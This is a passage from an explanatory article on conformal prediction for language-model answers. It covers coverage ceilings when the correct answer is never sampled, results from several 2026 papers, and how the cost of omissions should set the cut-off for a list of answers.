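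This variant achieved the 90% target on all 12 datasets tested. On a set of 1,030 concrete samples, its intervals were 15% wider for unusual inputs than for ordinary ones. A standard conformal method's intervals were 17% narrower for the unusual inputs, although it had less information about them. The variant did worse than the standard method on data about the stability of an electricity grid, where its intervals were 4% narrower for unusual inputs and the standard method's were the same width for both. On a score that combines interval width and misses, the variant was best or statistically tied for best on nine of the 12 datasets.

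The method relies on the posterior being wide where the model lacks information. If the posterior has collapsed onto one wrong model, its draws all give nearly the same interval, and the conformal step can correct that interval only by a uniform amount.

### Answers the model never gives

These methods assume that the ranking includes the correct answer. An image classifier ranks every label, but nobody can rank every possible sentence, so a list of free-text answers usually contains only those that a language model has generated. If the correct answer isn't among them, no cut-off can include it.

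Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability r on each sample. The chance that K independent samples are all wrong is (1 − r)^K. For r = 0.1, this is 59% with five samples and 12% with twenty. For r = 0.001, it is still 98% with twenty. More samples therefore help a lot on questions the model sometimes gets right, but hardly at all on questions it almost always gets wrong.

Three papers from 2026 measure or bound the effect. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimum risk level, the lowest miss rate that any selection from the samples could achieve. The paper estimates this level by dividing the number of held-out questions with no correct sample by one more than the total number of held-out questions. If 30 of 199 questions had no correct sample, the estimate would be 30/200,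 or 15%. The paper's guarantee needs a slightly higher figure, 31/200, because the new question could also have no correct sample.

They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. The lists typically failed to meet target miss rates below the estimated minimum, but met or came close to targets above it. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns.

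Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, split the overall miss rate into two parts:

P(miss) = P(never sampled) + P(sampled) × P(filtered out | sampled).

Conformal prediction controls only the last probability. The table shows how often the sampled answers for TriviaQA questions did not include the correct one. A second model judged whether answers meant the same thing.

| Model | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
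|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The larger model did better with five samples than the smaller one with twenty. With five samples, the 8B model missed the correct answer 17.8% of the time. If filtering then removed the correct answer in 10% of the remaining cases, the overall miss rate would be 17.8% + 82.2% × 10%, or about 26%, rather than the 10% that a developer who looked only at the filtering would report.

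These percentages depend heavily on the standard for a correct answer. When Hu and colleagues graded the 8B model's answers by sentence similarity instead, the never-sampled rate with five samples was 1.1% when the required similarity was 0.5 and 13.5% when it was 0.7. A lenient grader can hide the problem by accepting wrong answers that resemble the right one.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) gives the lowest ceilings. Each model wrote five clarified versions of every question and answered each version ten times. The table shows how often the correct answer appeared among these 50 answers.

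| Questions | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| OpenNQ | 70% | 73% | 56% |
| AmbigQA | 67% | 73% | 63% |
| PopQA | 53% | 49% | 37% |
| SimpleQA | 37% | 34% | 21% |

Azizi used the mass above the correct answer to set the cut-off, with adjustments for uncertainty, and aimed for 90% coverage. Only two of the 18 combinations reached 90%, both on AmbigInst. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equaled the share in the table. We would expect this when more than 10% of the held-out questions have no correct sample. Those questions receive the worst possible value, which pushes the cut-off so high that the lists include almost all of the model's answers.

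Even so, the lists were short. On SimpleQA, Qwen3's lists averaged 1.77 answers, so 50 samples had apparently produced only one or two different answers to most questions. These lists contained the correct answer only 37% of the time, so a short list is weak evidence that a language model knows the answer.

Making the cut-off depend more strongly on the measured model uncertainty didn't help. Across repeated splits of the data, lists averaged about 2.21 answers with or without the extra weight. The extra weight could not have raised the ceiling, since the cut-off only chose among the same samples.

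The ceiling rose slowly with model size. Over all six sets of questions, the correct answer appeared for 61.1% of questions with Qwen3 8B and 66.0% with Qwen3 32B. Samples from a different model would recover only some of the missing answers, because pairs of models agreed on whether the correct answer had appeared for about 81% of questions, compared with 50% to 53% expected by chance. Pooling samples from two equally good models with that level of agreement would raise the ceiling by about ten percentage points.

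A system can also try to detect when its list is inadequate. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the correct answer would appear in the list. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it selected, against 65% overall, but this was still well short of 90%. A separate detector, which used the 50 answers, added "none of these" to the list for 46% of questions. The correct answer was missing in 57% of those cases. Counting these correct warnings as successes raises coverage to 92%, but that figure would mislead a user who needed an answer and received only a warning.

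### What an omission costs

Conformal prediction finds the cut-off for a given miss rate, but the user has to choose that rate. The choice depends on what happens when the correct answer is missing and how hard it is to deal with a longer list.

Suppose that checking one listed answer costs c and omitting the correct answer costs L. The expected cost of a list is then

c × (number of answers listed) + L × P(correct answer not listed).

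Adding an answer y increases the first term by c and reduces the second by L × p(y|x), so y belongs on the list if p(y|x) is greater than c/L, which is the minimum probability. If L, the loss from an omission, is ten times c, the loss from a check, the minimum is 0.10. This is the cut-off from the first section, which kept A, B and C under the average but only A under f1. If L is five times c, the minimum rises to 0.20 and C drops off the average's list. If L is a hundred times c, the minimum falls to 0.01 and D, with a probability of 0.02, joins the list. The choice between p_f and p can therefore matter as much as the values of c and L.

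A minimum probability and Cho's rule can give very different lists. Suppose a question has one right answer and 50 equally likely candidates, and omitting the right answer is ten times as bad as having to check one candidate. Cho's rule lists all 50. A minimum probability based on that ratio lists none, because checking all 50 would be five times as bad as the omission. A minimum probability suits someone who wants to keep the combined burden of checks and omissions low and can accept more omissions on hard questions. Cho's rule is better for someone who needs similar coverage for every kind of question and can accept longer lists.

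Omitting some answers can be worse than omitting others. A doctor may want to rule out a dangerous illness with a probability of 0.02 before a harmless one with a probability of 0.13. If L depends on the answer, the best list keeps every y for which p(y|x) × L(y) is greater than c. That list can include D and leave out C, which is not possible with any value of τ.

People often have to act without being able to check the answers first. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider someone who wants a payoff they can rely on with probability 1 − α. They prove that a well-designed list of answers contains all the information this person needs. The best policy is to find each action's lowest payoff over the listed answers, then take the action whose lowest payoff is highest.

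Suppose that one action pays 10 if A is correct and nothing otherwise, while a safer action pays 6 if A or B is correct. If the list is A alone, the first action is better. If the list is A and B, the first action might pay nothing, so the cautious person takes the safer one. Adding B therefore reduces the payoff they can rely on from 10 to 6, whereas adding some other answer might not reduce it at all. Kiyani and colleagues show that, as a result, the best lists need not come from a single cut-off on any ranking of the answers, and a stricter target can remove an answer that a looser one kept.

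A person who wants the highest average payoff would do better with the probabilities, if they are calibrated. Under the average of the three models, the first action is worth 10 × 0.60 = 6.0 and the safer one 6 × 0.85 = 5.1, so this person takes the first even though B is on the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a list gives no quantitative assessment of risk. For example, the list doesn't show whether B is nearly as likely as A or much less likely.

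The worst case over the list also ignores what happens when the correct answer isn't on it. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) accounts for this by using the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the stated coverage. If the safer action loses 100 when C is correct and C is not on the list, its worst expected payoff is 6(1 − α) − 100α, where α is the miss rate. At 90% coverage this is −4.6, and it is positive only if α is below about 5.7%. A higher coverage target usually makes the list longer, and once the list includes C, a cautious person would not take this action at all.
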